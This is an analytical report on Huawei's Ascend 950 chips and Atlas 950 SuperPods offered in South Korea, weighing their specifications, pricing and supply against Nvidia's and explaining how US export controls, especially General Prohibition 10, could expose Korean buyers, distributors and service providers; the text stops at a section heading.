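# Huawei's Ascend 950 SuperPods in South Korea: US export controls, alliance politics and buyers' response

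## What Huawei is offering in South Korea

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and chips, is trying to sell artificial-intelligence (AI) hardware in South Korea. It is offering its Ascend 950 chips, which perform the calculations for AI models, and the Atlas 950 SuperPod, which links many of these chips to work as one computer. Its subsidiary Huawei Korea first promised such products in December 2025. In July 2026 a Korean newspaper reported that sales would begin in the fourth quarter, and in November the subsidiary's head said that selling was under way. Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no named Korean customer. The offer is also a political issue because South Korea is a military ally of the United States, and the US government says that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks breaking its export controls.

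These chips are called accelerators. Running an AI model means multiplying very large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of those multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the Korean market, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units), while Huawei and most Korean chip designers call theirs NPUs (neural processing units). Companies need accelerators for training, which sets the numbers inside a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a request.

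Winston Jiang, Huawei's head in South Korea, told a business audience in November 2026 that the subsidiary had operated there since 2012 and had about 220 employees, 84% of them local (방, 2026, *한국화웨이 총괄 "하모니OS 탑재 단말기 올해 1억대 돌파*, ZDNet Korea). He listed telecoms operators, internet companies, banks, schools and hospitals among its customers. Huawei has not previously sold AI accelerators in Korea.

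### The US rules in outline

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American controls on commercial exports. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), apply to goods, software and technology leaving the United States, and to US items that a company in another country sends onward. They also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

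The Entity List, part of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), names foreign companies, institutions and people that the US government regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to supply them with items covered by the EAR must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS added Huawei and dozens of its affiliates to the list in May 2019, citing a US indictment that accused the company of violating sanctions on Iran.

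The listing restricts what others may supply to Huawei but does not in itself forbid anyone to buy from it. According to Jiang, LG and Samsung use Huawei's data-storage equipment on a considerable scale. Buying Ascend chips is legally riskier than buying storage, because BIS guidance of May 2025 treats the chips themselves as likely to have been produced in violation of export controls.

### What Huawei said, and what others reported

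Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, first presented the Ascend 950 publicly on 18 September 2025, in a keynote at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) gives specifications and release dates but does not list the countries where the product would be sold.

Huawei Korea held a press briefing, "Huawei Day 2025", at a Seoul hotel on 26 December 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Launch AI Chip in Korea Next Year* (2025), chief executive Balian Wang (spelled Valian in some outlets) said the company planned to launch "AI computing cards" and data-centre products in 2026 and wanted to give Korean companies a second option beyond Nvidia. Financial News' *Huawei Considers Launching AI Accelerators in Korea* (2025) reported a weaker commitment, saying Wang "hoped" to launch the Ascend 950 series in 2026.

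Wang also said that Huawei would sell whole clusters, with its own networking and storage included, rather than individual chips as Nvidia does. In *화웨이코리아 “AI반도체 '어센드 950' 출시 기대*, a report on the briefing for the Korean electronics industry newspaper ETNews, 남궁 (2025) added that Huawei Korea was already discussing Ascend 950 clusters with some Korean companies, which the article did not name. Wang said Huawei might not need local partners because it could install and service the systems itself, according to Yonhap news agency coverage cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 2026 Ascend 950 Sales in South Korea* (2025).

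Huawei (2026) presented the Atlas 950 SuperPod at a trade fair in Barcelona on 1 March 2026, as a general offer to buyers outside China. The next news about Korea in particular came on 1 July, when ETNews published *화웨이 AI NPU 서버, 4분기 韓 상륙…엔비디아에 도전장* (정, 2026). The report cited industry sources, not a Huawei announcement, and it set off most of the later coverage.

정 reports as confirmed that Huawei Korea was working on a sales strategy targeting a fourth-quarter launch. 정 describes a simultaneous debut of both Ascend 950 models only as "likely", and understood that two distributors had been chosen. Preparations included technical training, a pricing policy and perhaps a separate brand name for Korea.

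정 wrote that Huawei now planned to sell single chips as well as complete systems, and to sell through distributors. Both details contradict what Wang had said in December. Either the plan changed in those six months or one of the accounts is wrong; Huawei has given no public explanation. Selling single chips would let a small buyer try a few cards before committing to a cluster.

English-language coverage followed within days, with TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Plans 4Q26 Korea Launch of Ascend AI Chips* (2026) on 2 July and Tom's Hardware's *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (2026) on 6 July. The Tom's Hardware article names the distributors as Hansol PNS and SK Shieldus. Both articles retell the ETNews report, including its claim that Huawei would undercut Nvidia on price, so neither is independent confirmation.

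Huawei next commented on the subject on 24 November 2026, when Jiang spoke at a breakfast meeting for chief information officers in Seoul. Someone in the audience asked when Huawei's Ascend chips would come to Korea, and Jiang answered "세일즈중" (*seiljeu-jung*), as 방 reported. The phrase joins the English word "sales" to a Korean ending that means "in the middle of". It can mean that the chips are on sale or that Huawei is trying to sell them. Jiang gave no customer, quantity or delivery date.

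Three days later the Russian technology site iXBT went further and reported, crediting the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, that Huawei had begun deliveries to South Korea (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее*). This is weak evidence because the article names no buyer and its account of distributors, training and pricing matches what ETNews had reported in July.

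### The two chips

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, which share the same computing die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic) but have different memory. It offers both because a language model answers a request in two stages, and different parts of the hardware limit the speed of each. In the first stage, prefill, the chip processes the entire prompt in parallel and uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, so the limit is computing speed. In the second stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again for each new token, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor.

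Xu said the 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, and the 950DT is for decode and training. Both chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and sits close to the processor. The 950PR has a cheaper version and the 950DT a faster one, and Huawei describes both as its own. The keynote did not include the 950PR's memory figures, but they appear in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, and the research institute Epoch AI repeats them.

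| As announced | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Prefill, recommendation | Decode, training |
| Speed in FP8 | 1 petaflop | 1 petaflop |
| Speed in FP4 | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB per second | 4 TB per second |
| Link to other chips | 2 TB per second | 2 TB per second |
| Planned release | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

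A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. FP8 and FP4 are number formats that use eight and four bits; fewer bits mean faster arithmetic but less precision. The two products differ mainly in memory bandwidth. A chip serving a single user must read all of a model's numbers once for every token. If those numbers fill 100 GB, each read takes about 62 milliseconds at the 950PR's announced rate and 25 milliseconds at the 950DT's.

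The 950PR arrived roughly on time. Huawei launched it with a plug-in card called the Atlas 350 at a conference for its Chinese partners, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* (2026), and 정 puts the start of mass production in April 2026. The best date for the 950DT is second-hand. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) cites the *South China Morning Post* as reporting that the first cluster using it began work in China in mid-November.

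At least one finished product falls short of the 2025 figures. For its Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DT chips, Huawei lists 6.43 petaflops in FP8 and 768 GB of high-bandwidth memory. That comes to about 0.8 petaflops and 96 GB per chip, a fifth less speed and a third less memory than Xu announced. The memory bandwidth is still 4 TB per second. Huawei may reserve the full specification for other products, so a Korean buyer would have to check the data sheet of the exact machine on offer.

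### How large is an Atlas 950 SuperPod?

Huawei (2025) defines a SuperPod, which it spells "SuperPoD", as "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines". In an ordinary data centre, servers exchange data over a network much slower than the connections inside each server. A SuperPod narrows that gap with a fast interconnect called UnifiedBus and lets the chips use a shared pool of memory. Software can then spread one large model over many cabinets, and the chips spend less time waiting for data. Xu told the Shanghai audience that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, and that Huawei was joining more chips together to compensate.

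The number of chips is less clear than most news reports suggest. The design that Xu announced in September 2025 had up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. It had 160 cabinets, 128 for chips and 32 for communications equipment, and took up 1,000 square metres of floor. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* gives 64 chips per computing cabinet, and 128 × 64 = 8,192. At about 1 petaflop each in FP8, the chips provide about 8 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), the speed Huawei advertised.

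The system Huawei took to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was an eighth of that size. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026), citing Huawei's website, described a 1,024-card machine with 1 exaflop in FP8. Each card is one chip, since 1,024 chips at about 1 petaflop each make about 1 exaflop. Huawei offers the Atlas 950 SuperPod on its product page with either 64 or 1,024 NPUs, which means one cabinet or sixteen.

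The smaller number looks like the current product's real maximum, not just the size of an exhibition model. Huawei unveiled the successor, the Atlas 960 SuperPod, in September 2026, and Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) reported that it raised the maximum from 1,024 cards to 4,096. The Atlas 960 is also smaller than Xu's plan a year earlier, which called for 15,488 chips. Huawei has not said publicly why either system came out smaller. Customers can still connect several SuperPods into what Huawei calls a SuperCluster, but traffic between SuperPods has to cross an external network, so eight 1,024-chip systems are not equivalent to the 8,192-chip design.

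The only size reported for Korea is the "up to 8,192" chips that 정 gave on 1 July and Tom's Hardware repeated five days later. The number comes from the 2025 keynote, and neither article quotes a Korean price list or an order. Searches to 6 December 2026 found no statement from Huawei Korea about which configuration it offers. Going by the product page, a Korean company ordering an Atlas 950 SuperPod today would choose between a 64-chip cabinet with about 64 petaflops in FP8 and a sixteen-cabinet system with about 1 exaflop. Smaller purchases are possible if Huawei sells cards and servers separately in Korea. The Atlas 350 card holds a 950PR and works alone or in groups of two or four, and the air-cooled Atlas 850 server starts at eight NPUs, according to Forrester. The "AI computing cards" that Wang promised in December 2025 could be the Atlas 350, though Wang did not name a model.

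## Price, performance and supply compared with Nvidia

Huawei is targeting Korean companies that find Nvidia's chips too expensive or cannot get them soon enough. *통신 장비 진입 전략과 유사…화웨이 AI 칩 '가격' 앞세워 빈틈 공략* (권, 2026), a companion article to the ETNews report of 1 July, put Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at 80 to 90% and described companies competing for scarce chips. 권 expected Huawei to advertise prices less than half of Nvidia's, much as it had used cheap equipment to enter Korea's telecoms market around 2013.

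According to TrendForce's summary of the ETNews report, Huawei Korea will argue that the 950PR gives about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 at about a quarter of the cost. That would be roughly 11.5 times the performance per dollar of purchase price, but neither number is reliable enough for a Korean buyer to depend on.

### Checking the H20 claim

The 2.87 figure is based on arithmetic speed in a single number format. Huawei rated the Atlas 350, the card that holds a 950PR, at 1.56 petaflops in FP4 and called this 2.87 times the H20's speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The H20 has no native support for FP4, so nobody can check the ratio by running the same FP4 test on both. In FP8, which both support, the advantage would be similar, at about 2.6 times. The Atlas 350 should reach about 0.78 petaflops if it runs FP8 at half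 its FP4 speed, as the 950PR does, and Nvidia specifies about 0.3 for the H20.

That helps with prefill. Decode depends on memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 4 TB per second compared with the Atlas 350's 1.4 TB. For a single user, an H20 could generate an answer almost three times as fast. Real workloads mix the two stages. The Chinese technology site Mydrivers, cited by TrendForce, reported that the Atlas 350's gain over the H20 was at most 60% in multimodal generation, which can produce images as well as text.

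The claimed price, a quarter of the H20's, does not match what buyers in China reportedly pay. Tom's Hardware cited 111,000 yuan (about $16,000) for the Atlas 350 and $15,000 to $25,000 for the H20, but warned that such chips have no real street price. A quarter of the H20's price would be $3,750 to $6,250. Even if the Atlas 350 has 2.87 times the H20's performance, at the reported prices it gives 2.7 to 4.5 times the performance per dollar, compared with 11.5 times if it sold for a quarter of the H20's price. Huawei Korea could charge less than Huawei does in China, but searches to 6 December 2026 found no published Korean price.

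The H20 is also the wrong comparison for Korean buyers, who can order stronger Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after US restrictions blocked sales of those chips there. Epoch AI considers Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell the closest match to the 950PR, since both have 2 petaflops in FP4 and 1.6 TB per second of memory bandwidth. A quotation for that card would be more useful to a Korean company considering the 950PR than any H20 price.

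### Comparison with the H200 and the B300

Tom's Hardware reported in July that Huawei concedes the 950PR is slower than Nvidia's H200 but argues that linking thousands of chips makes up the difference. The H200 is from an older generation than the B300, the chip in the Nvidia GB300 systems that companies are installing now.

The table compares both with Huawei's products. All four prices are uncertain, and none is for the Korean market. The H200 price is the least reliable because it comes from a forecast by the investment bank KeyBanc, reported by the finance site Parameter, that Nvidia could sell about 1.5 million H200s in China for $30 billion. A teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop.

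| | Atlas 350 (950PR) | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price used | $16,000 (reported in China) | $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | $20,000 (implied by forecast) | $40,000 (Epoch AI's rough figure) |
| Speed in fastest format | 1.56 petaflops, FP4 | 2 petaflops, FP4 | 2 petaflops, FP8 | 13.5 petaflops, FP4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
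| Teraflops per dollar | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.09 GB/s | 0.20 GB/s | 0.24 GB/s | 0.20 GB/s |

At these prices, Huawei has no advantage in arithmetic or bandwidth per dollar. The H200 matches the Huawei chips on arithmetic while using FP8, a more precise format than the one behind Huawei's figures. In FP8, the Huawei chips drop to about 0.05 teraflops per dollar. The 950DT does best on bandwidth, where it equals the B300, so it is most competitive for text generation.

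A chip's specifications can overstate or understate its performance in use, so a buyer would prefer an estimate of its actual output. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) models complete systems and estimates that one GB300 delivers 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference output of a 950DT and eight to ten times its training output. The gap is wider for training because training needs more raw arithmetic and constant communication across the cluster.

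Those ratios imply that if Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, a 950DT has to cost about $12,000 to $14,000 to match it on inference per dollar, and about $4,000 to $5,000 to match it on training. The "below half" price that 권 expected would not be enough by itself, because Huawei would need to undercut the B300 by about two-thirds for inference and almost nine-tenths for training. A company that cannot get Nvidia chips for many months might still pay more per unit of work to start sooner.

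Huawei's claim to lead in whole-system performance depends on a system size it may no longer sell. In September 2025, Xu said the 8,192-chip design would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's planned NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*. The largest version on Huawei's product page now has 1,024 chips, an eighth as many. An eighth of the computing power would be about 0.84 times the NVL144's, so the current product would be slower.

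By Cunningham's ratios, the 1,024-chip SuperPod would do the inference work of four or five of Nvidia's current 72-chip GB300 NVL72 racks, but it would fill sixteen cabinets.

Connecting more chips can slow communication between them. Epoch AI notes that any chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all transmit at once. Huawei's 8,192-chip design connects chips in layers, first within a cabinet of 64, then among sixteen cabinets, then among eight such groups. Distant chips share links that can become congested. Huawei's figure of 2 TB per second is probably the sum of both directions. It describes how fast a chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach a particular chip more slowly. Huawei does not publish the figures needed to determine this, such as the data rate between the two halves of a system, so a buyer would have to test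 the system with its own model.

### Tests on real chips

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, ran small tests on a 950PR for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In one, the chip followed a chain of memory addresses, reading each one to find the next. The average delay was about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 tasks running and 182 with 56, then jumped to 391 with 64. The jump is consistent with a chip that has 56 cores of the relevant type, so that any further tasks wait for a second round. Tests like this help show how the hardware is organized but do not predict how many users a server can handle.

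They also found many variants of the 950PR and 950DT, with different core counts, cache sizes and memory stack heights. Only some of the dies and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Some variants may exist only for testing. Two products sold as "Ascend 950" can therefore differ a good deal.

The most favourable result comes from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that uses Huawei's chips. It claims 1,589 tokens per second per chip for its M4 model on the Ascend 950DT, level with rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing, 2026, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, 7 December). However, MiniMax compared different models on different chips, and a model that does less work per token is faster on any hardware. M4 also moves part of its working memory to solid-state drives to get around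 the chip's limited memory. The result is good news for a company that wants to run M4, but it is weak evidence of how other models would perform on the 950DT.

*Huawei is now renting out its most advanced GPU clusters* (Amir, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has compared the Ascend 950 to the H200. The comparison overstates the Ascend 950's computing speed but is about right for the 950DT's memory bandwidth.

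Buyers have independent cost figures for Nvidia's systems. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model on a GB300 rack and calculated a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens. That figure applies when each user receives 50 tokens per second, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Calculating the equivalent for a SuperPod in Korea requires knowing Huawei's price there.

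### Moving from CUDA to CANN

CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips, includes compilers and libraries of kernels, the small, highly tuned programs that carry out each step of a model. Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. A company that runs a popular model through standard serving software may have little to change, because others have already written the Ascend kernels. But a company with its own CUDA kernels has to rewrite and retune them, then check that the model still gives correct answers.

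Huawei has tried to make it easier to switch from Nvidia's CUDA software. Epoch AI notes that the Ascend 950, unlike earlier Ascend chips, has hardware support for the method of running parallel tasks that CUDA is built on. Huawei has also published much of the source code for its own software, CANN, and is connecting it to widely used tools such as PyTorch and vLLM.

Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI puts CANN years behind CUDA, while Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed". DeepSeek's experience supports both views, depending on the task. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Yet Huawei had V4 running on the Ascend 950DT when DeepSeek released the model in April 2026, and on 30 September DeepSeek published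 Ascend versions of its own tools for matrix multiplication and for communication between chips.

DeepSeek also appears to use the hardware at scale. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 meeting with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that it had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham concluded that this many chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's inference and much of the later work on its models. There is no proof that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for V4's pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

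A Korean company that wants to serve DeepSeek's models would thus benefit from work that DeepSeek and Huawei have already done. The risk is greater with other models, because weaker software can make a chip much slower. When V4 Pro came out, Shan and colleagues got only one or two tokens per second per user from the MI355X chip made by AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. AMD's engineers then improved total output more than a hundredfold in 26 days on the same hardware. Nvidia's chips ran the model from the first day with the two main open-source serving programs, although Nvidia's own program failed on it.

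### Electricity, servicing and dependence on Huawei

The Atlas 350 is rated at 600 watts, 200 more than the H20. Running at that level all year, it would use about 5,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At an illustrative 13 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $680, or 4% of the card's reported price. The card also uses power when idle. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested showed 203 watts with no program running.

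The rest of the data centre adds to the power needed. For Nvidia's B200, Shan and colleagues use 2.17 kilowatts per chip, including the server and the building's overheads. Large SuperPods also need thousands of optical links. Huawei said new optical units in the successor system save more than 550 kilowatts across 4,096 chips, or about 134 watts per chip, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Buyers of the Atlas 950 would not get this saving.

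Tom's Hardware and TrendForce reported that Korean industry observers expect power use and heat to count against Huawei. This objection may be overstated for inference, since Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, and about a third as much as Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. The greater difficulty may be finding space, power connections and cooling for several times as many chips.

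Servicing terms are unknown. A buyer would need to know whether Huawei or a distributor does the repairs, who holds spare parts in Korea and how long it takes to replace a failed board. 권 adds that buying a whole cluster, with Huawei's cards, servers and network, makes the customer more dependent on Huawei. Nvidia's large systems also use a proprietary network, NVLink, so a customer that already uses them would depend on both companies. Having two suppliers could still help it bargain with Nvidia.

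The hardware may also lose value quickly. According to TechNode, Huawei plans to release the 950DT's successor, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, months after the planned Korean launch. Under Huawei's roadmap, that generation would double performance.

### Who makes the chip and its memory

Huawei designs the Ascend 950, and China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, manufactures it. According to TrendForce's summary of a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, sources said SMIC uses its N+3 process. Epoch AI reports that N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, so more of each silicon wafer is usable.

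Sources disagree about where the memory comes from. Huawei says it developed the HBM itself, calling it HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, and 정 repeated this. When Huawei promised in-house HBM in September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* called the promise bold. By July 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Huawei assembles the memory from dies from foreign sources.

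Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably has no HBM and instead uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper, slower memory found in phones, probably from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor for HBM, and the bandwidth is half that of the 910C for the same capacity. However, Shan and Patel, who had a 950PR to test, call its memory HBM. For the 950DT, Epoch AI expects real HBM, mostly from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC, with the rest smuggled from abroad.

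These accounts are partly compatible if Huawei designed the memory's connections and packaging but bought the silicon inside from other companies. "Self-developed" would then accurately describe the design but give a misleading impression of the supply. Huawei has not named a supplier, and Epoch AI inferred its account of the 950PR from a photograph and a data sheet.

### Can Huawei supply Korean buyers?

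Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million accelerators from Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are so much faster, Huawei's output comes to less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power. The *Wall Street Journal* has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. The breakdown by chip is less certain:

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Assumed source of memory |
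|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It derived them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. It also assumes that the 950DTs made this year have 96 GB of memory, like those in the Atlas 650E server.

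On these numbers, Huawei could easily fill a single Korean order. The 320,000 950DTs are enough for about 310 SuperPods of 1,024 chips, so one would take about 0.3% of the year's output. A 950PR order should be easier still, since that chip does not draw on scarce HBM.

Large or repeated orders would compete with those of Chinese customers. Shan and Patel say DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for much of a year, could support a training programme, mostly on Chinese hardware, for one model on the scale of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Memory will limit how fast Huawei can expand. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. CXMT is adding capacity quickly, but other Chinese chip designers want its memory too. A Korean company that plans to start with one cabinet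 and add more in 2027 would need its first contract to set delivery dates for the later cabinets.

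## How US export law reaches a Korean user of Ascend chips

A Korean company normally needs no US licence to import Nvidia chips, even those faster than any Ascend. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to China and certain other countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to that group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). South Korea is not among them. Ascend chips are different because BIS suspects that they were made in violation of US export law, which forbids anyone to deal in goods when they know of such a violation.

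A Korean buyer breaks this prohibition only if four conditions are all met. American technology must have gone into the chip's design or manufacture, which brings the chip under the EAR. Someone along the way must have needed a US licence and not obtained it. The Korean company must then buy, use, finance or service the chip, or do something else the rule forbids. It must also know about the violation, though US law defines "know" broadly.

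### From American technology to a Chinese chip

The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some goods that have never been in the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip can be covered if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as a program for designing circuits. It can also be covered if the factory that makes it, or an essential machine in that factory, is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

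The factory route is very broad. Even a production or testing machine built outside the US counts if its maker relied on the listed American technology. One such machine on the production line of SMIC, which manufactures the Ascend 950, could therefore be enough to bring the chip under US export law.

The chip must also meet a condition about who is involved or where it is going. BIS relies on two versions of the rule:

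- The Entity List version covers chips produced, bought or ordered by companies that have a particular footnote beside their names on the list. Huawei has had footnote 1 since 2020.
- The advanced-computing version covers chips above a performance threshold. In November 2024 it applied only to chips going to certain countries or to companies with Chinese parents. BIS widened it to all destinations in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. It rescinded most of that scheme in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster points out.

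A chip can be subject to the EAR and still be legal, because many transactions in such goods need no licence. BIS therefore also has to identify a transaction that needed one.

### The missing licences

BIS did this on 13 May 2025 in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), a three-page document about advanced chips from Chinese companies. It lists three points at which somebody probably needed a licence. For the Ascend 950 they would be these:

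1. Huawei sends the design files to SMIC.
2. SMIC delivers the finished chips to Huawei.
3. Huawei, as a footnoted company on the Entity List, takes part in developing or producing the chip.

The first two can happen entirely inside China, since the EAR also regulate transfers within a foreign country. One unlicensed step is enough to taint the chip.

BIS has published the least evidence for this part of the argument. It says there is a "high probability" that a licence was necessary, but it does not name a machine, a design program or a shipment, and it wrote the guidance four months before Huawei announced the Ascend 950. Its conclusion is an inference, but a reasonable one for any advanced chip made today, because few factories could do without American technology at every essential step.

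BIS controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately from the chips. Epoch AI suspects that some 950DTs contain smuggled HBM. If they do, those units would be tied to an export violation even if SMIC's factory used no American technology. Buyers can't easily tell which units these are.

Delivery to Korea might add another. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that advanced chips covered by the EAR need a licence when they go to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, wherever the subsidiary is, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Huawei Korea is such a subsidiary. If Huawei ships Ascend 950s to it before they go to distributors, that shipment would appear to need a licence as well. Shipping straight to a Korean distributor might avoid this requirement, but it would not undo a violation in China.

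### What General Prohibition 10 forbids

The EAR contain ten general prohibitions. Most concern sending goods somewhere, but the tenth covers almost anything that a person might do with a tainted item. The full list appears in BIS's *Part 736*, and many different companies in Korea could fall under it:

| Forbidden act | Who in Korea might do it |
|---|---|
| Order or buy | A distributor or the final customer |
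| Sell, transfer, export or re-export | A distributor, or an owner selling used servers |
| Finance | A bank that funds the purchase |
| Loan | A company that leases out the hardware |
| Transport, forward or store | A freight company, warehouse or data centre |
| Use | A company running AI models on the chips |
| Service | A maintenance contractor |
| Remove, conceal or dispose of | An owner trying to get rid of the hardware |

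Negotiating can also be a violation. BIS's *Part 764*, the EAR's chapter on enforcement, forbids people to "conduct negotiations to facilitate such activities". A company could therefore be at risk before it signs a contract. So could Hansol PNS and SK Shieldus, the two distributors that Tom's Hardware named, if they are arranging sales. It is harder to say whether renting Ascend computing time counts as "use", a question that belongs in the discussion of Huawei's cloud service.

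A company that already has the chips cannot solve the problem just by switching them off, because the list also covers storing and disposing of them. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) concluded that data centres wishing to comply would have to stop using such chips until the supplier confirmed that BIS had authorised them or the data centres obtained authorisation themselves.

The BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 does not cancel General Prohibition 10. In it, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing advanced chips until further notice. But according to Crowell & Moring, that relief covers only the requirements in the guidance itself, which deals with chips going to Chinese-owned companies.

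The scope of "service" is disputed. Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, reports in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that BIS officials have taken a very broad view in talks with industry. By his account, they said that updating software could count as servicing a chip if the software supports the chip's use, and that a company could be liable for supplying any part that someone else will put into a server containing a covered Chinese chip.

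BIS's broad reading would reach Korean companies that never touch an Ascend chip, such as a maker of server components. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because a company that sells a power supply for a server is arguably not using or servicing the server's chip. His objection is a good one, since General Prohibition 10 applies to acts involving the tainted item, and the power supply is a different item. When he wrote in August 2025, BIS had given this reading only orally, and he urged it to publish its reasoning.

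### What it means to know

A Korean buyer could not safely rely on the defence that it did not know of a violation, even though it is unlikely to have seen the contracts between Huawei and SMIC. Under the EAR, a person knows of a violation if they are aware of a high probability that it has occurred or will occur.

By announcing in its May 2025 guidance a "high probability" that Chinese advanced chips involved unlicensed transactions, BIS tried to give every potential buyer the awareness that the definition of knowledge requires. It addressed the warning to companies "in the United States and abroad". In Lichtenbaum's view, anyone who buys these chips after the guidance effectively has that knowledge.

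BIS had used the method before. It had usually applied General Prohibition 10 to companies that discovered and reported their own illegal exports, which then had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave permission. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS began to publish a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of the EAR. Anyone who refuelled or repaired a listed aircraft could no longer claim not to know about the apparent violation. The list grew to hundreds of aircraft, and BIS said the measure effectively grounded them for international flights from Russia.

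The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft has a registration number and flight records show where it has been, whereas BIS has identified Ascend chips by model and performance class and inferred the violation from how the industry works. A buyer of an Ascend 950 could therefore more easily dispute that a violation took place than an airline mechanic could with a listed aircraft, but would have little more basis for claiming that nobody had warned it.

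Companies also cannot protect themselves by deliberately avoiding information. When a rule depends on what a company knows, BIS tells it to look for "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper transaction.

### The guidance's list, checks and single exception

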